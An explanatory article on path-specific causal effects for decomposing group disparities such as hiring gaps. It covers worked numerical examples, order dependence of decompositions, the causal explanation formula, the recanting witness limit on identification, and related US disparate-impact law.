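# Path-specific effects for decomposing group disparities: edge consistency and the recanting witness problem

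## What does it mean to split a group disparity by causal pathway?

A path-specific effect is the part of one variable's influence on another that travels along chosen causal routes. Researchers in statistics and computer science use these effects to split up a disparity, the observed difference in average outcome between two groups. Suppose an employer scores every job applicant, and one group scores lower on average than another. The employer might mark people down on seeing a name that suggests the lower-scoring group. Or the employer might ignore group entirely, but members of that group have had less schooling, or have less experience because earlier employers turned them away. Any of these causes, or any mixture of them, could produce the same gap.

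The usual statistical checks measure only the size of the gap. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US regulators, a hiring procedure deserves a closer look if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, an audit of AI résumé screeners, accept such comparisons as an early warning but object that they leave out the mechanism behind the gap, on which legal liability depends.

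A gap of zero can also mislead. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* discusses a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis (blood clots) through a chemical in the blood, but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also carries a clotting risk. If the two effects balanced, women on the pill would have clots about as often as other women, and a simple comparison would show neither effect. Similarly, two groups could receive equal average scores because an employer marked down the group whose members were better qualified on average.

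### The hiring example and its four paths

A causal graph is a drawing in which arrows run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop. The graph for the hiring example has four variables. A is the protected attribute, the group characteristic, such as race or sex, whose influence is in question. It is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the other group. L is schooling, M is work experience and Y is the hiring score. Arrows run from A to L, M and Y, from L to M and Y, and from M to Y. A missing arrow is also an assumption, because it rules out a direct effect of one variable on another.

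Following the arrows from A to Y gives four paths:

- **A→Y.** The scorer responds to group membership itself, or to some sign of it that the graph leaves out, such as a name.
- **A→M→Y.** Members of the group have less experience for reasons unrelated to schooling, for instance because earlier employers refused them, and the scorer rewards experience.
- **A→L→Y.** Members of the group have less schooling, and the scorer rewards schooling.
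- **A→L→M→Y.** Members of the group have less schooling, the lack of it keeps them out of jobs where they would have gained experience, and the scorer rewards experience.

Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. The arrow A→Y stands for every influence of A on Y that does not pass through schooling or experience. If the graph also included the applicant's name, part of that influence would instead follow a path through the name.

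The same graph can describe problems other than discrimination. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, draw it for a trial of job-search workshops for unemployed people. In their graph, A is the invitation to a workshop, L is the participant's confidence in their own abilities, M is finding a job and Y is mental health. The workshop might improve mental health by building confidence, by leading to a job, by building confidence that then leads to a job, or in some other way.

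### Effects, confounders and mediators

Researchers use potential outcomes to define influence precisely. Y(1) is the score an applicant would get if A were set to 1, and Y(0) is the score the same applicant would get if A were set to 0. Only one of the two ever happens for each applicant. The total effect of A on Y is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the average over the whole population.

The disparity is E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0], where the vertical bar means "among people with". It compares two sets of people, whereas the total effect compares the same people under two conditions. The two quantities can differ when A and Y have a common cause, called a confounder, which makes the groups differ for reasons unrelated to A's influence.

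*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) uses an invented hiring example to show how much a raw disparity can differ from a causal effect. The attribute is a past criminal conviction. Half the applicants are men and half are women, and 99% of the men but only 1% of the women have a conviction. The employer hires 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one. For women, the rates are 1% and 5%. A conviction therefore greatly reduces the chance of being hired for both sexes. Yet the employer hires 5.95% of all applicants with a conviction and 5.15% of those without, so a conviction looks like a slight advantage in the raw figures. Sex confounds the comparison, because nearly all the applicants with convictions are men and this employer prefers men.

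The repair is to work out the rate for each sex separately and then weight the sexes by their share of all applicants. If everyone had a conviction, the employer would hire 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 3.5% of them. If nobody had one, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 12.5%. The total effect of a conviction is a loss of nine percentage points. In general, for an attribute value a and a confounder C,

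P(Y(a) = y) = Σ P(Y = y | A = a, C = c) × P(C = c),

where the sum runs over all values c of the confounder. Statisticians call this the adjustment formula.

Schooling and experience are mediators, variables on a path from A to Y that transmit some of A's influence. Treating a mediator like a confounder is a common mistake. For example, comparing only applicants with equal schooling removes the part of the total effect that runs through schooling. In the hiring example, no arrow points into A. If no unmeasured variable influences both A and the other variables, the disparity equals the total effect, so splitting one also splits the other. When there are confounders, some of the disparity is not an effect of A, and an analyst has to set that portion aside before dividing the rest.

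The direct effect is the influence that bypasses all the mediators, here A→Y alone. The indirect effect is the influence that goes through them, here along the other three paths. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives a practical interpretation of both for sex discrimination, which also applies here. For the reference group, the direct effect is the change in the average score if the employer treated their applications as though they came from the other group, with schooling and experience unchanged. The indirect effect is the change if the applicants had the schooling and experience typical of the other group, but the employer treated them as before.

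Direct and indirect effects are only two ways of grouping the paths. Steen and Vansteelandt ask how much of the workshop's benefit comes through finding a job, which puts A→M→Y and A→L→M→Y in one set and the remaining two paths in the other. A path-specific effect can be defined for any set of paths, including a single path.

All these effects involve potential outcomes that nobody observes, but researchers can sometimes compute them from data. In the conviction example, we could answer a question about hypothetical hiring by applying the adjustment formula to observed rates, assuming that sex is the only common cause of convictions and hiring. A quantity is identified when researchers can compute it from the distribution of the observed data under their stated causal assumptions. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give the test for when this fails.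 If two causal models have the same graph and imply the same available distributions but different values of the quantity, then it is not identified, and more data of the same kind will not help. Some path-specific effects are not identified even with data from perfect experiments.

### Why anyone would treat the paths differently

One reason to split a disparity by pathway is that the remedy depends on the pathway. If the gap in scores runs through A→Y, the remedy is up to the scorers. But a gap that runs through schooling would recur every year even if the scorers ignored group membership, so the remedy has to come much earlier in the applicants' lives.

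People also judge some paths to be fair and others unfair. Pearl quotes a 1996 US appeals court ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". In causal terms, this question is about the direct effect of changing race while leaving qualifications as they were. Nabi and Shpitser see the same intuition behind Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiments, in which reviewers receive identical résumés under white-sounding and Black-sounding names. Nabi and Shpitser propose defining discrimination in general as an effect along disallowed paths, and they leave the choice of paths to people who know the setting. For example, a fitness test may be reasonable when hiring a construction worker but not an accountant,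 even though the path from sex through the test result to the hiring decision has the same form in both cases.

US employment law makes a related distinction without using causal graphs. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which the employer acts on the attribute itself. Disparate impact is the use of a practice that is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on one group. Disparate impact doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that is critical of the doctrine, recounts the case's history in detail. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence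 test. Both requirements had little to do with job performance and disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees. The Supreme Court held them unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, and a case now has up to three steps. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can answer that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. A raw gap is not enough to meet the first step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court refused to infer discrimination from the different racial makeup of two kinds of job at salmon canneries, and required plaintiffs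 to isolate the practice responsible.

The term "redlining" comes from mortgage lending, where lenders refused loans to whole neighborhoods, many of them Black, regardless of the individual borrower's finances. An address or a first name can similarly act as a proxy for race, so a screening program that never receives an applicant's race may still respond to it. In their audit, Yu and colleagues assign education and work experience to a business necessity path, and name and address to a redlining path. They describe disparities along the first path as legally permissible and those along the second as impermissible.

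*Griggs* shows that this mapping is too neat. The diploma requirement worked through education, along A→L→Y, and the Court struck it down because the jobs did not call for a diploma. Whether a schooling path is defensible depends on the arrow L→Y, that is, on whether the employer has good grounds to reward schooling in that particular job. Measuring how much of the gap flows along the path cannot settle that. Yu and colleagues concede in a footnote that how one judges the pathways depends on legal and social context. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, similarly argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the legal test for an AI screener is the same as for any other screening device, namely whether it measures what the job requires.

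Federal agencies are pulling back from enforcing disparate-impact law. An April 2025 executive order told them to give such claims low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026. A proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that Title VII itself has not changed and that private and state-law claims remain available.

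The opinion also bears on which paths count as acceptable. On its reading, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and selection procedures are presumed to be job-related. A schooling path that would have been hard to defend under the EEOC's guidelines could be acceptable under that standard, even though every number in the decomposition would stay the same.

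### From path coefficients to switched-off paths

The idea of dividing an effect among paths is about a century old. The geneticist Sewall Wright developed path analysis around 1920, combining correlations with assumptions about what causes what, and social scientists later took it up in the form of linear structural equation models. In a linear model each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. Leaving out constants, the hiring example would read:

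L = αA + noise

M = βA + γL + noise

Y = δA + κL + λM + noise

Each Greek letter is the coefficient of one arrow, which is how much the variable at the arrow's head changes when the variable at its tail rises by one unit. The effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. A→Y contributes δ, A→M→Y contributes βλ, A→L→Y contributes ακ and A→L→M→Y contributes αγλ. The total effect is the sum of the four.

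This works because a coefficient in a linear model is the same for everybody. Suppose instead that the employer counts experience only for applicants with a degree. Then the effect of a year's experience depends on L, so M→Y has no single coefficient to multiply by the others along the path.

Pearl illustrates the difficulty with a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. Suppose one patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug's direct effect on this patient then depends on the level at which we hold aspirin. If we hold aspirin at a fixed dose, the drug works. If we hold it at the level the patient would have chosen without the drug, which is none, the drug does nothing. Pearl calls the first effect the controlled direct effect and the second the natural direct effect.

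Indirect effects were harder to define. An experimenter can block the paths through a mediator by holding the mediator fixed, but cannot block the direct arrow by holding any variable fixed. In his book the previous year, Pearl had treated the indirect effect as having no operational meaning. The solution was to reverse the natural direct effect by withholding the drug but giving the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Any change is then due to the aspirin. As Steen and Vansteelandt note, the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had laid the groundwork for this in 1992, under the names "pure" and "total" effects.

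In 2001 Pearl also extended the idea from two bundles of paths to any selection of paths. The analyst switches off individual arrows and leaves the variables free to vary. A variable at the end of a switched-off arrow responds as if its cause still had the value it would take in the reference condition, while everything along the chosen paths responds to the change. Pearl thought this was closer to many real policies than fixing a variable. If a law forbids employers to ask about sex, and nothing else in the application reveals it, the direct arrow from sex to hiring is switched off. The paths through schooling and experience still operate as before, and any remaining preference is the indirect effect.

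The 2001 paper also considered a graph like the hiring one but without the direct arrow. It reported that the effect along the counterpart of A→L→M→Y is not identified in that graph, even when no unmeasured variable influences two others. Pearl left it to "inquisitive readers" to determine which path-specific effects are identified in such models, and Avin and colleagues published an answer four years later.

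## How is the effect along one set of paths defined, and do the parts add up?

To calculate an effect with some arrows switched off, researchers use nested counterfactuals, potential outcomes whose inputs are themselves potential outcomes. If experience were the only mediator, Y(1, M(0)) would be the score of an applicant whom the employer treats as a member of group 1, but who has the experience they would have gained as a member of the reference group. Nobody can observe this score directly, because A would have to be 1 for the employer and 0 for everything that shaped the applicant's career.

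### Working back from the outcome

With several mediators, the expression can have many layers. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, gives a recursive rule for writing it out. Choose the paths of interest, start at Y, and look at each arrow that enters it:

- If the arrow comes from A, enter 1 if the arrow lies on a chosen path and 0 if it does not.
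- If the arrow comes from another variable and does not lie on a chosen path, enter the value that variable would have if A were 0 throughout.
- If the arrow comes from another variable and lies on a chosen path, apply the same rule to that variable, as though it were the outcome.

The graph has no loops, so the process always ends.

For the path A→M→Y, we start with the three arrows into Y. The arrows from A and L are not on the path, so A enters as 0 and schooling enters as L(0). The arrow from M is on the path, so we repeat the step for the arrows into M. The arrow from A to M is on the path, so A enters as 1 there, while schooling again enters as L(0). The result is Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0))). This is the score of an applicant who has the schooling of the reference group and whom the employer scores as a member of that group, but who has the experience that a member of group 1 with that schooling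 would have gained.

The same procedure gives an expression for every path in the hiring example:

- **A→Y:** Y(1, L(0), M(0, L(0)))
- **A→M→Y:** Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0)))
- **A→L→Y:** Y(0, L(1), M(0, L(0)))
- **A→L→M→Y:** Y(0, L(0), M(0, L(1)))
- **Both paths through L:** Y(0, L(1), M(0, L(1)))

The path-specific effect is the average of the chosen expression minus E[Y(0)], the average of Y when every path carries the reference value. Shpitser notes that this is equivalent to Pearl's original definition, which switches off arrows in the model itself. In a linear model, the effect is again a sum of products of coefficients. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) shows this for a case with several unfair paths. In the linear hiring model, the joint effect of the two paths through L is α(κ + γλ).

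Schooling appears twice in each expression because it affects the score both directly and through experience. For A→L→Y alone, schooling takes different values in the two places. The employer sees the schooling the applicant would have had in group 1, while the applicant's experience reflects the schooling they would have had in the reference group. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, distinguish three kinds of intervention. A node intervention sets A to one value for everything it affects. An edge intervention can set a different value for each arrow out of A, and a path intervention can set a different value for each path. Taking the two paths through L together requires only an edge intervention, with 1 on the arrow A→L and 0 on the other two. Separating them requires a path intervention, because both paths start with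 A→L and A would need a different value for each. The calculations below keep the two paths together because separating them raises an identification problem.

### The hiring example in numbers

Every variable is 0 or 1. L = 1 means the applicant finished school, M = 1 means they have relevant experience, and Y = 1 means they pass the screening, so the mean score is the pass rate. The figures are invented, and we assume the variables have no hidden common causes.

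In the reference group 60% of applicants finished school, against 40% in group 1. Among those who finished school, 80% of the reference group and 60% of group 1 have experience. Among those who did not, the figures are 40% and 20%. The mean score for an applicant with given characteristics is

0.1 + 0.2L + 0.2M + 0.3LM − 0.1A.

The employer therefore subtracts 0.1 if an applicant is in group 1, whatever the applicant's record. Experience adds 0.2 for applicants who did not finish school but 0.5 for those who did.

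In the reference group, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64% have experience, and 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% have both experience and schooling. The group's mean score is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.492. In group 1, 36% have experience and 24% have both, so the mean score is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.24 − 0.1 = 0.224. The total effect is 0.224 − 0.492 = −0.268.

For the mixed cases, we take each probability from the group whose value the arrow carries. If only A→M carries a 1, schooling stays at 60%, but applicants gain experience at group 1's rates. Then 44% have experience, 36% have both, and the mean score is 0.416. The edge g-formula, a result of Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, justifies this mixing under certain assumptions. The eight possible settings give these means:

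| A→Y | A→M | A→L | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.492 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.392 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.416 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.388 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.288 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.324 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.224 |

We can split the total effect by starting in the top row and switching the arrows from 0 to 1 one at a time. Switching A→Y takes the mean from 0.492 to 0.392, a change of −0.100. Switching A→M next takes it to 0.316, a change of −0.076. Switching A→L last takes it to 0.224, a change of −0.092. The three changes sum to the total effect, −0.268, because each step begins where the previous one ended.

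### Why the order matters

Switching A→L first lowers the mean from 0.492 to 0.388, so schooling accounts for −0.104 instead of −0.092. Switching A→M next contributes −0.064 instead of −0.076, and A→Y still contributes −0.100. These parts also sum to −0.268. Schooling's share of the total effect is 39% in this order and 34% in the other, although the data and the causal model are the same.

The cause is the 0.3LM term. Switching A→M lowers the chance of having experience by 20 percentage points at either level of schooling. When 60% of applicants have finished school, experience adds 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38 on average, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.076. When only 40% have finished school, experience adds 0.32 on average, so the loss is 0.064. The 0.012 difference comes from schooling and experience acting together, and it is counted in the effect of whichever of the two arrows we switch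 first.

Three arrows can be switched in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Here they produce only two different splits, because only the relative order of A→M and A→L matters. When the effect is measured as a difference, the direct part is the same in every order, since the employer's deduction does not depend on schooling or experience. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that one can also split a ratio, in which case the parts multiply to give the total. Group 1's pass rate is 0.224, or 46% of the reference group's 0.492. The direct part of this ratio depends on the order, since switching A→Y first multiplies the pass rate by 0.80 and switching it last multiplies it by 0.69.

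The two figures for schooling measure the effect of the same reform under different conditions. If a government gave group 1 the same schooling as the reference group and changed nothing else, group 1's mean score would rise from 0.224 to 0.316, a gain of 0.092. If the employer had already stopped deducting points and the other barriers to experience were already gone, the same reform would raise the mean from 0.388 to 0.492, a gain of 0.104. An analyst who knows which reforms will come first therefore has a reason to prefer one order, but someone who only wants to know how much of the gap is "due to schooling" does not.

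Shpitser defines the effect along a chosen set of paths as the change from the reference condition when those paths are switched on. The effect along the other paths is the rest of the total effect, so the two parts always add up to the total. But this definition measures the second part with the chosen paths already on. If we choose A→M→Y, its effect is −0.076 and the effect along the other paths is −0.192. Measured from the reference condition, the effect along those other paths would be 0.288 − 0.492 = −0.204.

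Measuring every part from the reference condition treats them all alike, but the parts may then not add up to the total. In our example they are −0.100, −0.076 and −0.104, which sum to −0.280 and overshoot the total by 0.012. One remedy, which Steen and Vansteelandt describe for direct and indirect effects and attribute to VanderWeele, is to report the interaction as a separate item, so that the total is −0.280 + 0.012. This avoids an arbitrary choice but leaves an item that belongs to no single path.

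### The finest possible split

Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, study what happens when each of the four paths gets its own part. Their graph is the same as the hiring one, and in its letters the general nested counterfactual is

Y(a, L(a′), M(a″, L(a‴))).

Each of the four a's controls a different path. To measure the effect along a path, we change its a from 0 to 1 and hold the other three fixed. Those three can be set in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, so each path's effect has eight versions, for 32 in all. Picking one version for each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums. Daniel and colleagues show that exactly 24 of these sums equal the total effect in every model, one for each order in which the four a's can be changed from 0 to 1.

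With n mediators, each of which may affect the later ones, there are 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! orders, so three mediators give 8! = 40,320 orders. Keeping the two paths through L together reduces the 24 orders in the hiring example to six. Daniel and colleagues recommend this kind of bundling as one simplification.

Daniel and colleagues also suggest averaging over all the orders. For our three-part split, this gives −0.100 for A→Y, −0.070 for A→M→Y and −0.098 for the paths through L, which sum to −0.268. The averages treat the paths evenly but do not correspond to any particular reform. Daniel and colleagues say they know of no intuitive interpretation of the averages when there are two or more mediators, and they advise also reporting how much the versions vary. Another option is to pick one path of interest, measure its effect from the reference condition, and consider only the orders that begin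 with it. With four paths, this leaves six of the 24 orders.

They criticize an earlier study by Albert and Nelson that measured the effect along every path from the reference condition and reported each effect as a percentage of their sum. These percentages add up to 100, but the sum of the effects generally differs from the total effect. In the hiring example, the paths through L would get 0.104/0.280 = 37%, which differs from their share under either order.

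How much this matters depends on the strength of the interactions. In a linear model without interactions, all the versions are equal. Daniel and colleagues applied their method to 1,275 men in Izhevsk, Russia, to study how heavy drinking raises blood pressure. The mediators were body mass index and GGT, a liver enzyme that rises in the blood with drinking, and the model included interactions between drinking and the mediators so that the versions could differ. Heavy drinking raised systolic pressure by an estimated 7.6 mmHg (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). The eight versions of the effect through GGT alone ranged only from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg, and those of the direct effect from 5.07 to 5.25, so sampling error was a much larger source of uncertainty than the choice of order.

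### From the total effect to the observed disparity

So far the parts have summed to the total effect, which differs from the observed disparity when there are confounders. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, therefore split the observed disparity instead and add a "spurious" part for the association that confounders create.

Let W stand for all the mediators together, which in the hiring example are schooling and experience. Their main result, the causal explanation formula, amounts to three steps from the reference group's average to the other group's:

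Spurious part = E[Y(0) | A=1] − E[Y | A=0]

Indirect part = E[Y(0, W(1)) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=1]

Direct part = E[Y | A=1] − E[Y(0, W(1)) | A=1]

The spurious part compares the two groups as they would be if A were 0 for everyone. The indirect part is the change in group 1's average outcome when its members' mediators take their actual values instead, and the direct part is the further change when the employer also responds to their actual group. When we add the three parts, the intermediate terms cancel and leave E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0], which is the disparity. The parts add up this way in any causal model, with or without interactions.

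The spurious part can be far larger than the disparity. In the invented example of criminal convictions, the disparity was +0.8 percentage points (5.95% against 5.15%). Of the applicants with a conviction, 99% were men, and without their convictions the employer would have hired 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 5% = 19.85% of the group. The spurious part is therefore 19.85 − 5.15 = +14.7 points, and the effect of the conviction is 5.95 − 19.85 = −13.9 points. This effect is entirely direct because the example has no mediators. It is larger than the total effect of −9 points, which averages over everyone, because Zhang and Bareinboim average over the people in group 1. Here they are mostly men, and a conviction lowers men's hiring rate more than women's.

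Zhang and Bareinboim treat the spurious part as a possible form of discrimination, and whether it is acceptable depends on the confounder. In their hiring example, a company hires purely on education, and education also makes people less religious. The company hires far fewer believers, but the direct and indirect parts are zero, so the whole gap is spurious. The company can defend itself by arguing that education is a legitimate requirement. It could not make that argument if the confounder were, for example, the neighborhood where applicants grew up.

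The formula measures the indirect part as a change from the reference condition, but the direct part with the mediators already changed. Zhang and Bareinboim write the direct part as minus the effect of the reverse change, from 1 to 0. They prove that in linear models, the disparity also equals the plain sum of the spurious part and the direct and indirect parts, both measured from the reference condition. Linearity is sufficient but not necessary. The plain sum holds in our hiring example even though schooling and experience interact, because A does not interact with either of them in determining the score. The indirect part for schooling and experience together is 0.324 − 0.492 = −0.168 and the direct part is −0.100, which sum to −0.268.

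When A interacts with the mediators, the sum of the direct and indirect effects can be badly wrong. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the direct effect was −0.81 and the indirect effect −0.80, each measured from the reference condition. They add up to −1.61, although a difference between two probabilities can't be below −1, and the actual disparity was 0.009. Changing only the attribute or only the mediators made a positive decision much less likely, but changing both left its probability almost unchanged.

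Researchers still use these three terms. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) apply them to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They report a positive spurious effect on the risk scores of African-American defendants relative to all others.

Zhang and Bareinboim also use the formula to predict the disparity that would remain if a policy closed one of the channels, by deleting the corresponding term. In a simulated example with a gap of 0.352, deleting the spurious term leaves 0.121, deleting the direct term leaves 0.277 and deleting the indirect term leaves 0.306, so they recommend addressing the spurious channel. This prediction is exact for the direct part, which comes last in the formula, but order dependence makes it unreliable for the others, because removing an earlier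 part can change the size of the later ones. In the conviction example, deleting the spurious term predicts a disparity of −13.9 points, but the disparity would be −9 points if men and women were equally likely to have a conviction.

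## Why can some path effects not be computed even from perfect experiments?

The calculations for the hiring example kept the two paths through schooling together. Their effects cannot be computed separately, even by a researcher who can run any experiment on any number of people. Avin and colleagues described this limit in 2005, introducing it with a medical example.

### Painkillers and antibiotics

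AZT is a drug for AIDS with harsh side effects. In the example, it can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Pneumonia leads patients to take antibiotics, and headaches lead them to take painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through the painkillers. This gives four paths:

- AZT→survival
- AZT→pneumonia→survival
- AZT→pneumonia→antibiotics→survival
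- AZT→headaches→painkillers→survival

Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients on the drug took only the painkillers they would have taken without it. This blocks the path through painkillers and leaves the other three open. We could ask the same question about antibiotics, for instance to study whether they interact badly with AZT, but researchers can answer only the question about painkillers.

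For painkillers, two experiments are enough. One withholds AZT and records how many patients get headaches. The other gives everybody AZT, sets headaches to present or absent (a perfect experiment can set any variable) and records survival. If S is survival and H is headaches, the answer is

Σ P(S(AZT, h) = s) × P(H(no AZT) = h),

where the sum runs over both values h. Fixing headaches at their no-AZT level does the same job as fixing painkillers there, because headaches have no other route to survival. The multiplication is valid if the graph has no hidden common causes, since a patient's tendency to get headaches without AZT then reveals nothing about their survival on AZT with headaches set to h.

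Pneumonia, by contrast, affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. The antibiotics question is about patients who have whatever pneumonia they would get on AZT, but who take antibiotics for whatever pneumonia they would have had without AZT. To answer it, we need to know what pneumonia the same patient would have both with and without AZT.

Suppose 30% of patients get pneumonia without AZT and 50% get it with AZT, and patients take antibiotics exactly when they have pneumonia. AZT may only add cases. Then the 30% who would take antibiotics if not given AZT are all among the 50% who are ill on it, and 20% of patients have untreated pneumonia. Or AZT may protect those 30% and make a different 50% ill. Then the antibiotics all go to patients without pneumonia, and 50% have untreated pneumonia. Survival could be very different in the two cases, but every trial would produce the same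 30% and 50%. Giving antibiotics to a random 30% of patients on AZT would not distinguish the cases either, because it would leave 35% with untreated pneumonia in both, rather than 20% or 50%.

### The recanting witness

Avin and colleagues turn this difference into a test that one can apply to any causal graph. Let Z be the cause whose value changes and Y the outcome. A variable R, other than Z itself, is a recanting witness if the graph contains all of the following:

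- a path from Z to R with every arrow switched on
- a path from R to Y with every arrow switched on
- another path from R to Y with at least one arrow switched off

This pattern is called the kite graph, after its shape. The path from Z to R is the string, and the two paths from R to Y are the sides of the kite. Each path can be a single arrow or pass through many variables.

R is called a recanting witness because, like a witness who takes back earlier testimony, it is inconsistent: along one path to Y it has the value it would take under one setting of Z, and along the other path the value it would take under a different setting. The definition leaves out Z because the experimenter chooses its value. Sending a 1 along one arrow out of Z and a 0 along another doesn't require knowing how any individual would have responded to Z.

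In the AZT example, pneumonia is a recanting witness for the antibiotics question, but headaches are not one for the painkiller question, because only one path leads from headaches to survival.

In the hiring example, the witness is schooling, L. To isolate the effect along A→L→Y, we turn A→L and L→Y on and L→M off, so schooling must take its group 1 value for the employer but its reference value for experience. The effect along A→L→M→Y alone has the same problem in reverse. Experience, M, is never a witness because only one arrow leaves it. The four paths form 16 sets, including the empty and full sets. L is a witness for the eight sets that contain exactly one of the two paths through schooling.

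Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, split the total effect along the same four paths. They change one path at a time, which produces a sequence of five average outcomes. Only the middle one, where the two paths through the first mediator carry different values, cannot be computed even from perfect experiments. But the separate effects of those two paths are each a difference between the middle average and one of its neighbors, so this one average prevents us from computing either effect. We can still compute their sum, because the middle average cancels when we add them.

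People particularly want to know some of the blocked effects. One is the part of the job-search workshop's benefit that comes through finding a job, which Steen and Vansteelandt asked about. It includes A→L→M→Y but leaves out A→L→Y, so confidence (L) is a recanting witness. A similar difficulty arises in *Griggs*. Suppose an employer has a good reason to reward experience but not to reward a diploma. A court might then want to separate the harm done by the diploma requirement, along A→L→Y, from the harm that arises because people without diplomas found it harder to gain experience, along A→L→M→Y. Without further assumptions, no study of these variables can separate the two.

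### Two models with the same experimental results

Avin and colleagues prove that a witness blocks identification by building two causal models that agree on every experiment but not on the effect. They start with only two variables, Z and R, and one arrow, Z→R. Z is a fair coin flip. The population consists of three equally common types of unit, which respond to Z as follows:

| Type | R(0) in Model 1 | R(1) in Model 1 | R(0) in Model 2 | R(1) in Model 2 |
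|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter can set Z, set R, set both, or only observe, and the two models predict the same results in each case. Setting Z to 0 makes R equal 1 in two thirds of units, and setting Z to 1 makes R equal 1 in one third. Setting R leaves Z equally likely to be 0 or 1, because R does not influence Z. Setting both variables leaves nothing to observe. Without intervention, the combinations (Z=0, R=0) and (Z=1, R=1) each occur with probability 1/6, and the other two each occur with probability 1/3.

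The two models differ in how they pair the two potential outcomes within a unit. In Model 1, every unit has R = 0 under one setting of Z and R = 1 under the other. In Model 2, one third of units have R = 1 under both settings, one third have R = 0 under both, and one third switch from 1 to 0.

Adding two variables turns this hidden disagreement into a disagreement about a path-specific effect. The first variable, V, copies R. The second, the outcome Y, equals 1 if V is 1, if R is 1, or if a separate fair coin comes up 1. The graph now has the arrows Z→R, R→V, R→Y and V→Y, which form the smallest kite. The rules for V and Y are the same in both models, so every experiment on the larger system still gives the same results in both.

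If we send Z = 1 along the path through V and Z = 0 along the path that uses the arrow R→Y, then V takes the value R(1), while Y also depends directly on R(0). Y can be 0 only if R(1), R(0) and the coin are all 0.

- **Model 1.** No type has both R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 0, so the chance that Y = 0 is 0.
- **Model 2.** Type 3 has both. It makes up one third of the population, and the coin comes up 0 half the time, so the chance that Y = 0 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

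To get the path-specific effect, we subtract the average of Y when Z = 0 along both paths. In that case Y is 0 only when R(0) and the coin are both 0, which has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so the average is 5/6 in both models. The effect along the path through V is 1 − 5/6 = +1/6 in Model 1 and 5/6 − 5/6 = 0 in Model 2. We therefore cannot tell, even from perfect experiments, whether this path affects the average outcome.

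The total effect, however, is the same in both models. With Z = 1 along both paths, Y is 0 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so the total effect is 2/3 − 5/6 = −1/6. The effect along the path through V has the opposite sign from the total effect in Model 1 and is zero in Model 2. A researcher with all the experimental results could not tell which of these is correct.

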